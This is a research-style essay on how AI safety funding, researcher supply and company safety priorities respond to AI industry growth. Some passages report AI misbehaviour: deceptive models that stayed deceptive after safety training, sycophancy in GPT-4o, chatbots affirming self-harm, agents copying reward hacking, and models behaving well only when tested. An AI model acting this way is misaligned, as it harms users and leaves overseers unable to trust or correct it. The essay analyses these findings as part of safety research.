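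One forum writer made a quick guess that about 7% of Anthropic's stock will eventually fund good AI safety work, but warned readers not to rely on it. The writer assumes that founders own about 10% of the company and will spend 17% of that on good safety work, and that staff own more and will contribute about twice as much as the founders. Outside investors own about two-thirds, but only a few of them are safety donors. At the offering price, 7% of the company is worth about $105 billion, or nearly 60 times all the AI safety giving expected in 2026. Even if the guess is ten times too high, the money could fund the field at its 2026 level for about six years.

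This windfall depends on which company grows, not just on how much the industry grows. Many of Anthropic's employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long supported AI safety. Transformer reported that nearly 30 of them registered for one of the movement's conferences in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. If one of those companies overtook Anthropic, the same growth in AI wealth might produce much less money for safety.

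### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's success has enriched a single institution, the OpenAI Foundation, which is the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation held assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and its stake in the company was about 26%, not counting rights to further shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which shows that it gave away about $41 million in 2025, or about $1 for every $4,000 it owned.

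Giving has since increased. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars of it. The $1 billion is only 0.6% of the foundation's assets. Because it isn't a private foundation, it isn't subject to the US law that generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here.

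Only part of the money is for safety. Board chair Bret Taylor described a $25 billion commitment to "curing diseases and AI resilience" (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, according to its head (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*). Neither says how much of the $25 billion will go to each cause or when the foundation will spend it. If half went to resilience over ten years, the programme would get $1.25 billion a year, more than Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026.

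The foundation also supports causes unrelated to safety. In October 2026 it gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

The foundation's assets grew automatically with the company, but it had to hire people, choose causes and find recipients before its giving could grow. The share of its grants that goes to safety will also depend on what its board decides.

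### When share prices fall

Gifts of stock lose value when the share price drops. In Anthropic's first three days of trading, its share price moved by more than $30. The combined value of the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares fell from about $156 billion to $144 billion between a Thursday and the following Monday.

AI safety has lost promised funding before. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed the Future Fund, a charity that promised large grants to AI safety and other causes. FTX collapsed in 2022 amid fraud, and recipients lost promised grants or faced demands to return money. One person who remembers the period wrote that many people had left well-paid jobs to start safety organisations. When the money disappeared, more people were competing for roughly the old amount of funding.

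Transformer points out that Anthropic, unlike FTX, has a real product and revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and started much of the discussion about Anthropic's donors, expects that charities could keep donations they had already received even if the whole AI industry collapsed, because employees earned their shares legitimately. That would remove one danger of FTX's donations, but charities could still hire staff in expectation of gifts that never arrive.

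The harm from a fall in Anthropic's share price would depend on its cause. If the price fell because AI progress had stalled, the need for safety work might fall too. If it fell because a less careful rival had overtaken Anthropic, the need would remain but there would be less money to meet it. Donors can reduce this risk by selling their shares and buying other assets as soon as the rules allow.

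### Donors who own part of the company

A donor whose wealth depends on an AI company may not want to fund work that could hurt that company. Transformer expects little Anthropic money to reach groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. Safety tests and technical research that Anthropic can use are more likely to receive it. This could happen without anyone forbidding other grants, because thousands of employees with similar jobs and friends could make similar choices.

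The conflict is most serious for organisations that evaluate Anthropic. The company's policy recommends outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's 2026 version, wrote that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do these reviews. An evaluator that relies on such donations might hesitate to publish a finding that would lower Anthropic's share price.

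METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with on major risk decisions. Transformer found that other groups, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. METR's rule protects its independence but excludes a growing source of funds. If Anthropic's wealth becomes the field's main source of funding, evaluators with strict donation rules may grow more slowly than others.

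The bias may be milder than critics expect. The $40 million political gift went to a group that supports regulation of AI companies, including Anthropic. Amodei has publicly called for a slower pace of development, so he might help pay for the tools to enforce one. But neither example shows that Anthropic's donors would fund campaigners who want the company shut down.

New donors could also make the field less dependent on Coefficient. An estimate from early 2025 attributed more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding to Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and many groups got about 80% of their budgets from it. The foundation has also stopped funding many right-leaning and non-American think tanks, and it can't support political campaigns. Coefficient has asked for more independent funders. It estimates that the grants it recommends to other donors typically do two to five times as much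 good per dollar as its own marginal grants, because they include good work that it is badly placed to fund.

The new donors would help most if they decided independently what to fund. If they all followed Coefficient's advice, they might not widen the range of funded work. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, also makes this point.

One critic has made two predictions to test the worry about bias. By about 2031, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The critic would admit to being wrong if most of the funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic. However, groups that recommend limits could grow slowly for other reasons, such as donors of all kinds doubting that a pause is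 possible.

### Too few people to give the money away

Funding research well takes people who can judge proposals, and few do this for AI safety. In late 2025, Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators, who evaluated over $140 million of grants that year. A Coefficient employee guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide were seriously evaluating AI safety grants. If that number stayed the same, each person would have $30–60 million to evaluate out of the $1.8 billion expected in 2026.

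The shortage has already held back giving. A former Coefficient grantmaker recalled promising proposals waiting too long or being rejected because nobody had time to assess them. Donors who don't know where to give may also put their shares in donor-advised funds, which provide an immediate tax benefit but don't require annual payouts. An employee's pledge could then count as charity for years before any of the money reached researchers.

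Coefficient's experience suggests that hiring can fix this. When its technical team tripled, its giving rose three and a half times, and the foundation judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. But grants made before 2026 may have been easier to choose well than the next few billion dollars' worth will be. Grants also help only if there are enough qualified researchers to use them.

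### Government institutes

Public budgets have followed the industry's growth much less closely than AI shareholders' wealth has. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before release. The science and technology ministry, DSIT, planned to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. This was a 9% cut followed by a freeze, while the large cloud companies were raising their capital spending by about 70% a year.

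The government changed course in October 2026, promising the institute an extra £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked growing concern to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. If the extra money were spread evenly over the three years to 2029/30, the institute would have £100 million a year, about 1.5 times its 2025/26 budget. The cloud companies' spending, growing at 70% a year, increases by the same factor in under ten months.

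This looks more like a response to alarming events, as optimists would expect, than a budget that grows with the industry. The new plan would not automatically raise the institute's budget if AI investment doubled again.

The trend is less clear for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU AI Office, which also enforces Europe's AI law. McAleese's headcount covers both offices, but only for a single year, so it can't show whether their budgets have kept up.

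Headline figures for government money can also mislead. Britain's October package was about £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), but the largest part was for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The laboratory could reduce harm from AI-designed pathogens without helping to keep AI systems under control.

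Companies pay for some of this public work. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, though these probably cost the companies less to provide. OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the British institute created (Business Today, 2026). The institute tests models from both companies, so some of the questions about private donors also apply to it.

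## How quickly the supply of qualified researchers responds to money

If charitable giving to AI safety grows as projected in the tally of funders, the field will have 3.2 times as much money in 2026 as in 2025, but the number of researchers may grow by less. If qualified people are scarce, employers will bid against each other for them, and some of the new money will go to higher pay for people who would have worked on safety anyway.

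### What extra money buys

The outcome depends on the elasticity of supply, n, which is the percentage rise in the number of qualified researchers for each 1% rise in pay. If L is the number of researchers, w is their pay and A is a constant, then

L = A × w^n

Total spending on pay is w × L, which equals A × w^(1 + n). So if spending changes by a factor of F, pay per researcher changes by a factor of F^(1/(1 + n)) and the number of researchers by a factor of F^(n/(1 + n)).

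If F is 3.2 and n is 0.5, the field gets about 1.5 times as many researchers, and each earns about 2.2 times as much. If n is 2 instead, the field gets about 2.2 times as many researchers at about 1.5 times the pay. These values of n are illustrative, because nobody seems to have estimated n for AI safety.

Safety employers also compete with the rest of the AI industry. If researchers care about safety pay relative to pay in other AI jobs, and pay in those jobs multiplies by V, the number of safety researchers multiplies by only (F/V)^(n/(1 + n)). With F = 3.2, the results are:

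| n | Safety researchers, if other AI pay is unchanged | Safety pay, if other AI pay is unchanged | Safety researchers, if other AI pay doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |

If pay for other AI work also rose 3.2-fold, the extra money would not fund any more researchers. This matters for automatic growth because the boom that makes AI shareholders rich enough to donate also lets AI companies pay researchers more.

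The formula covers only spending on pay, but safety research also needs computing power. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, gave its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing and meals. A funder who can't find more researchers can still buy more computing for the existing ones.

### More applicants than places

Far more people want to enter the field at current pay than get in. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 fellowship. Mentors considered 804 of them and ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126 of those 189, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. With more places, it could have taken 50% more people from those its mentors had ranked.

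The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is part-time and remote, is easier to get into. In autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. The program still turned away people who would have been an excellent fit.

These numbers suggest that funding more places would quickly produce more junior researchers. SPAR grew from 46 projects in spring 2025 to more than 130 a year later, and MATS has moved to three fellowships a year.

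*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is publicly known about hiring in the field, found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and yet often leave places unfilled, so the number of places isn't the only limit. Either too few applicants meet the standard or the programmes can't recognise those who do. The review describes the second explanation as quite likely, since some programmes get thousands of applications and have little time to read each one.

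Many people who complete these programmes stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its four-month fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full time on safety at the company. The wiki page *Field Building Analysis* reports that 37% of people who took BlueDot Impact's introductory courses work full time on safety, but this figure covers only the 2022 cohort and comes from a weak source.

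None of these figures measures how many people would have entered the field without the programme. In MATS's 2025 survey of its alumni, 32 respondents credited the fellowship with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with professional connections. The respondents were probably more successful than the average fellow. But if a fellowship helps partly by showing employers that someone is already good, there are more capable people outside the field than the field's hiring suggests.

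### The shortage of people to supervise them

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. It concluded that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others was a major bottleneck, even at organisations that had money. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and reject juniors who might have become good with help. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in each cohort.

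The number of researchers able to supervise others can limit how fast the field grows. As a made-up example, suppose each senior researcher can supervise three juniors, and one junior in ten becomes able to supervise others each year. Then 100 seniors and 300 juniors produce 30 new seniors a year, so the field can grow by 30% a year if nobody leaves. If one junior in five becomes able to supervise each year, it can grow by 60%. A field whose funding triples in a year may therefore be unable to triple its staff unless it can also bring in seniors from outside.

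It is hard to say how long it takes to become an independent researcher. MATS fellows who show promise as independent researchers can get six more months of funding after the main programme, and then possibly another six, so some spend over a year in training. Interviewees told MATS that the usual three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision.

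SPAR, however, accepts mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow. This suggests the field can produce some mentors within a year or two. But a SPAR mentor may spend as little as two hours a week on a three-month project, which is much easier than directing a full-time team for years.

Research managers are scarce too. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) explains that people who care about AI safety generally want to do research rather than manage it. It adds that good managers needn't be great researchers and can come from project management or executive coaching. That would make the shortage easier to fix with money, although these managers would still need some familiarity with the research.

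Company money hasn't always been enough for teams to grow. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team expected a lack of managers to limit its growth, as a commenter on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* pointed out. In the MATS interviews, some large organisations had enough capacity to supervise new staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

### Bidding against AI companies

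Pay at the top of the AI industry far exceeds what charities can offer. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI had also offered retention bonuses of over $2 million, plus at least $20 million in extra shares, to keep staff from joining a rival. At $10 million each, Coefficient Giving's $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025 would have paid 14 people for a year.

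Very few researchers earn that much, but there is a pay gap at the bottom of the scale too. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. That is more than three times the MATS stipend, though MATS adds free housing and meals, and far more than universities usually pay postdoctoral researchers.

Governments also face hiring limits that higher pay wouldn't remove. Some of their posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy, and most of their posts are in capitals such as Washington or Brussels.

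People choose jobs for reasons other than money, which helps safety employers. Nolan reported that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some of them. But Anthropic also had popular models, gave its researchers a lot of autonomy, and could pay well, so its success doesn't show that a nonprofit with the same commitment could hire the same people on nonprofit salaries.

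When a safety researcher moves from a university to a company, the company's safety team grows but the total number of safety researchers stays the same. The field may lose capacity if the researcher used to train students. A grant that raises a senior researcher's pay also adds no researchers, but it can be well spent if that person would otherwise have left to make models more capable.

### What happened when other sciences got more money

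Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that American government spending on research and development raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the supply of researchers was quite inelastic. Goolsbee calculated that conventional estimates of how well such spending works may therefore be 30 to 50% too high. Companies without government money also had to pay the higher wages, so they did less research.

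AI safety is too small a field to have much effect on the pay of AI researchers in general. AI companies' spending on capabilities is more likely to cause the harm Goolsbee described, by raising the cost of hiring researchers for safety work.

A more recent estimate also suggests that supply is inelastic. Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, linked American inventors to the stock market value of their patents from 1970 to 2019. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents in that field rose by only 0.14%. The increase was 0.17% before 1995 and 0.07% after.

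If n were 0.14 for AI safety, 3.2 times as much money would buy only about 15% more researchers. But the 0.14 estimate is based on the value of inventors' patents, not on their pay. If a 1% rise in patent value raised pay by only 0.2%, the same data would imply an n of 0.7. Chemists and engineers may also find it harder to change field than people who already work on language models.

The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the number of postdoctoral researchers in biomedical labs rose quickly, while the number of principal investigators, who run the labs, barely changed. They found no clear evidence that scientific output rose faster than before, although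 nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money.

The budget then stopped growing, and by 2007 it was worth 6.6% less, after inflation, than in 2004. The young scientists trained during the boom had to compete for a shrinking number of grants. Among applicants who had never held a major NIH grant, the success rate fell from about 21% in 2003 to 15% in 2006.

Freeman and Van Reenen concluded that budgets should rise gradually, because doubling the speed of expansion more than doubles the disruption. For example, if disruption rises with the square of the number of people hired in a year, hiring 500 people at once causes five times as much disruption as hiring 100 a year for five years. However, the NIH could wait. If dangerous AI systems may arrive within a few years, slow growth has a drawback that their model leaves out.

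As in the NIH boom, the number of junior AI safety researchers is growing much faster than the number of jobs and supervisors they need. More people are due to finish fellowships in 2026 than McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. If funding then fell with AI share prices, newcomers would probably suffer most, as the youngest biomedical researchers did.

The comparison with biomedical research overstates how long it takes to train an AI safety researcher. In 2005, biomedical scientists winning their first major NIH grant were almost 43 on average, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology. Some people have led AI safety projects within a year or two of joining the field.

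### Can machine-learning researchers switch quickly?

There is good evidence that technically able people can do useful safety research soon after entering the field. Anthropic's fellowship doesn't require a doctorate or machine learning experience, and it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship. One group studied how a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. A model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference.

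These fellows aren't typical newcomers, though. The programme is selective, and its mentors suggest the projects. MATS also welcomes people without machine-learning experience, but in practice applicants need to have already produced some research, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd.

MATS distinguishes "iterators", who run experiments within an existing line of research, from "connectors", who start new ones. Most teams have wanted iterators, and the Anthropic fellowship shows that a good programme can produce them in months. Employers told MATS that the hardest skill to develop was research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two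 years as AI systems take over more of the experiments.

More funding would probably do much to increase the supply of people who can carry out a well-chosen project but, at least for a few years, little to increase the supply of people who can choose one. A sudden rise in funding would then mostly produce more junior researchers and better-paid senior ones. Over five or ten years, supply should respond more, because some of the juniors will have become seniors and students will have had time to react to the higher pay.

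Established university labs can partly ease the shortage. A professor who turns to AI safety brings years of experience in supervising research, and often several students. This may explain why the number of safety papers at the leading conferences rose far faster than the dedicated field could have trained people. But a professor who is excellent at machine learning may still be new to judging which safety problems matter most.

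## Whether company safety work shifts toward near-term product safety

An AI company can enlarge its safety staff every year and still neglect the dangers of more capable systems. Customers and courts notice when a chatbot leaks data or encourages a user's self-harm, so a growing company has commercial reasons to pay for product safety, meaning work on the models it sells now. Nobody can sue over a danger that hasn't appeared yet, so research on future dangers depends more on the convictions of managers and staff, which don't automatically grow with revenue.

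Forward-looking research can shrink as a share of safety spending even if no one cuts its budget. Suppose a company spends equally on product safety and forward-looking research, and that product safety spending has an elasticity of 1 with respect to investment while forward-looking research spending has an elasticity of 0.3. If investment grows tenfold, product safety spending also grows tenfold but forward-looking research spending only doubles, so its share falls from 50% to 17%. Total safety spending still grows sixfold, an overall elasticity of 0.78, so an outsider who saw only the total would think safety was nearly keeping pace with investment.

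### Where the border runs

In its company survey, the Future of Life Institute gave jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests and answers, as examples of product safety. It gave interpretability and "model organisms of misalignment" as examples of forward-looking research. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a fault, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it.

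Safety work counts as near-term product safety if it addresses dangers that current models pose, however severe those dangers are. A filter that stops a current model from helping to make a biological weapon is product safety, even though it could prevent a catastrophe. Research on deceptive models was forward-looking when no model could deceive anyone competently, but it becomes product safety once customers give deceptive models access to their computers.

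*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research: the research may improve the company's reputation, help the company comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. Training models on human feedback does all three, since it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to break the law and much more helpful.

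Model organisms do badly by the same criteria. News that a company has built a deceptive model might alarm the public and encourage new regulation. If the company's models later caused harm, a court might also be more likely to find it negligent, because its own research had shown the danger. Research on reducing models' tendency to seek power might make them worse at pursuing long-term goals, an ability customers want in an AI agent that manages a supply chain.

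Commercial incentives also favour some forward-looking research, such as interpretability. Most customers won't notice progress in interpretability, but it attracts technical staff, may help companies comply with rules that require AI decisions to be explainable, and could show developers how to build better models.

### OpenAI's dissolved teams

Most of the evidence for a shift comes from OpenAI, which has dissolved three teams concerned with the arrival of much more capable AI. Only the Superalignment team did mainly technical research, and OpenAI broke it up in May 2024. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) later reported a former researcher's estimate that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Some of this work moved elsewhere. Jan Leike, who had co-led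 the team, said he would continue working on AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Part of its work passed to the company's chief economist, according to Fortune (2024), but Brundage didn't say what the rest of the team would do. At least one member soon left, believing the work would be more effective outside the company.

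OpenAI's decision to disband its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 is much weaker evidence. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Their job had been to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. The head of safety systems left. OpenAI had now made its safety organisation report to a research leader twice in less than two years, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

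The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both accounts describe the same new arrangement, with different senior staff responsible for biological and cyber risks. The former head of Preparedness now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, which is at least as forward-looking as the old job.

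The Next Web also gives an argument for spreading safety work across a company. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can help change the model. But those specialists may spend more time on the next release. OpenAI hasn't published how its specialists divide their time.

Long-term work other than safety may also suffer. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* describes the researcher Tworek, who wanted more computing power and staff to study how models could keep learning from new data. People close to Tworek said OpenAI's leaders refused. If commercial pressure reduces long-term research in general, forward-looking safety research could shrink even at a company whose leaders don't oppose it.

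### Demand from courts and customers

Lawsuits have given companies a strong reason to spend more on product safety. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. The claims allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides.

OpenAI has since changed how it tests models for such failures. Its earlier tests checked a model's answer within a fixed conversation. In the new ones, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so testers can find problems that emerge only over a long exchange. OpenAI now routinely runs these tests before it releases a new model. It also set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, and received more than 1,000 applications. But it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, so its outside grants don't show a clear preference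 for product safety.

Pre-release testing takes more staff time as releases become more frequent. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in a memo quoted by WIRED that demands on safety were increasing because the company was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. Suppose a team of 20 people has 240 person-months a year and testing each release takes 10. Going from six releases a year to twelve would reduce the time left for research from 180 person-months to 120, a drop of one third with no budget cut. Better automated tests could prevent this by reducing the work per release.

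Business customers create similar demands. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter analysis of job advertisements at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, found that Anthropic had the most safety openings, including engineers for its Safeguards team, which builds protections into its products. OpenAI's safety openings were for conventional security work, and its alignment team wasn't advertising. This is weak evidence, because an AI tool sorted the advertisements and companies also hire without advertising. Anthropic was also advertising three interpretability jobs. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that described all its Safety Center's work as product safety, shows no sign of having had a forward-looking team that product work could have displaced.

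Commercial pressure doesn't guarantee enough product safety work either, so a company can neglect both product safety and longer-term safety work. Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research at OpenAI, left for Anthropic after receiving what two people familiar with the departure called an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

### What the companies publish

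Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They assigned each paper to one category after reading its title and abstract. Human feedback was the largest category, with 31 papers, followed by interpretability with 19, robustness to unusual or hostile inputs with 10, and tests for dangerous properties with 9. Only one paper was about model organisms, and none was about control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

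Interpretability made up nearly a quarter of the papers, but most of these came from Anthropic and may reflect the company's history more than commercial incentives. The human feedback category includes both methods already in use and speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to focus on the methods that would bring benefits sooner.

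The study can't show whether companies were moving towards product safety, because it gives one total for the whole period and leaves out work on everyday harms such as stereotyping. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty and power-seeking in future, but saw little reason for them to take up model organisms, the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or entirely new designs that would be safer from the start.

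The list of safety research teams and projects that OpenAI later gave the Future of Life Institute partly matches these predictions. It includes oversight and control, "faithfulness & anti-scheming" (work on models that hide their reasoning or aims), two kinds of interpretability, and a project to automate alignment research, which had been the Superalignment team's main plan. Since December 2025, OpenAI has published work in progress on a separate alignment blog, including a method for training agents to report their own misbehaviour. Anthropic still has alignment science and interpretability teams as well as Safeguards.

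These lists show that both companies still do forward-looking research, but not how much. The institute asked about technical safety research and gave topics such as interpretability as examples, so companies had little reason to list their product safety staff. The institute also stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, before OpenAI's July reorganisation.

A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), found that company research was increasingly about aligning and testing models before release, while problems that arise in use received little attention. This is nearly the opposite of what people who worry about a shift to product safety have concluded. The researchers searched 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and then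 a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and sorted these into eight categories.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for terms related to high-risk uses and failures, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and hallucinations. Only 4% of company papers mentioned any of them, compared with 6% of university papers. After adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked at a company, they found six company papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and none on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots. Later lawsuits were about these kinds of harm.

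The study attributes this gap partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely catastrophes over existing harms. If the second explanation is right, many company researchers chose to work on forward-looking problems even though product safety is commercially attractive.

But pre-release research isn't necessarily forward-looking. Strauss and colleagues count both work on deception and work that makes models more helpful as alignment, so growth in that category could be mostly product development. The data also end before most of the recent lawsuits.

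Much of the product safety work may also go unpublished. The study notes that a company has legal and commercial reasons not to publish evidence that its product harms people, even if its staff study that evidence closely. Delaney and colleagues add that publishing defences against jailbreaks could help attackers. A company could therefore move many people to product safety with little effect on its published research.

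### What the growth in conference papers consists of

The count of safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences also sorted them by topic. Of the 2,328 papers, 95% are from 2023 or later, so the totals mostly describe the recent growth:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
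| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Seven smaller topics | 80 | 3.4% |

Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, which mostly concern attacks on models and defences against them, make up a third of the papers. Adding alignment training brings the share to just over half, though some alignment training is meant for future systems. Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people can't easily check, accounts for 7%. Scheming and deception, control (9 papers) and model organisms (5) together account for 2%.

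Most of these papers come from universities, so they are weak evidence of what companies do. They also don't show a simple move towards product safety. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on scheming and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. The small number of papers on scheming probably understates the work, since much of it appears in blog posts and reports. Still, a reader who saw only the roughly hundredfold growth in conference papers on safety could easily overestimate how much research there is on models that deceive their developers.

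### Whether product work teaches methods needed later

A shift to product safety would matter less if it produced methods that also worked on future systems. Product safety and work on future systems do share some methods, such as training on human feedback. Widely used products also reveal faults that a small experiment might miss. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. This was a mild case of a model telling people what they want to hear, which would be far more dangerous in a system whose work they couldn't check.

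Human feedback also shows the limits of this overlap, because it works only when people can tell good answers from bad ones. That gets harder as models take on work their users don't understand. In an experiment that Delaney and colleagues cite, Anthropic researchers and others trained models to be deceptive and then applied standard safety training. The models generally stayed deceptive. Models that weren't trained to deceive might not behave the same way, but the result shows that methods that make a product behave well can leave a hidden fault in place.

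Companies that focus on product safety are likely to learn the most about failures that users can see and report. They are less likely to develop ways to identify a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, since users would see no problem to report.

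## Spread of AI capability to developers who spend little on safety

Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did all the safety work their models needed, a less carefully built model from another developer could cause a disaster. Total safety spending is therefore a poor guide to the risk of harms that a single model can cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Suppose three leading developers each spend $1 billion a year on safety and each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that year. A fourth developer has caught up with them in capability, but it spends $10 million and has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

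1 − 0.999³ × 0.95 ≈ 5.3%

If the three leaders double their safety spending and halve their risks, total safety spending roughly doubles, but total risk falls only to 5.1%. If the fourth developer does this instead, total safety spending rises by 0.3% and total risk falls to 2.8%.

Total risk depends on the number of developers as well as how careful each one is. If twenty developers each carry an independent 1% risk, their combined risk is 18%, so as more developers join, each must become safer to keep the total from rising.

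This argument doesn't apply to every harm. If a chatbot encourages some of its users to hurt themselves, the damage depends mostly on how many users it has, so the most popular developers matter most.

Models from careless developers might also make other developers' models behave worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found, in experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, that agents copied cheating from their teammates. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If this also happens between models from different companies, a careful developer's agents could copy cheating from a careless developer's agents on a shared project.

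### How capability spreads

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year because chips and training methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper distinguishes an access effect, which is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which is that each developer gets more performance for the same money. Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders can stay ahead even as other developers reach the level they used to be at.

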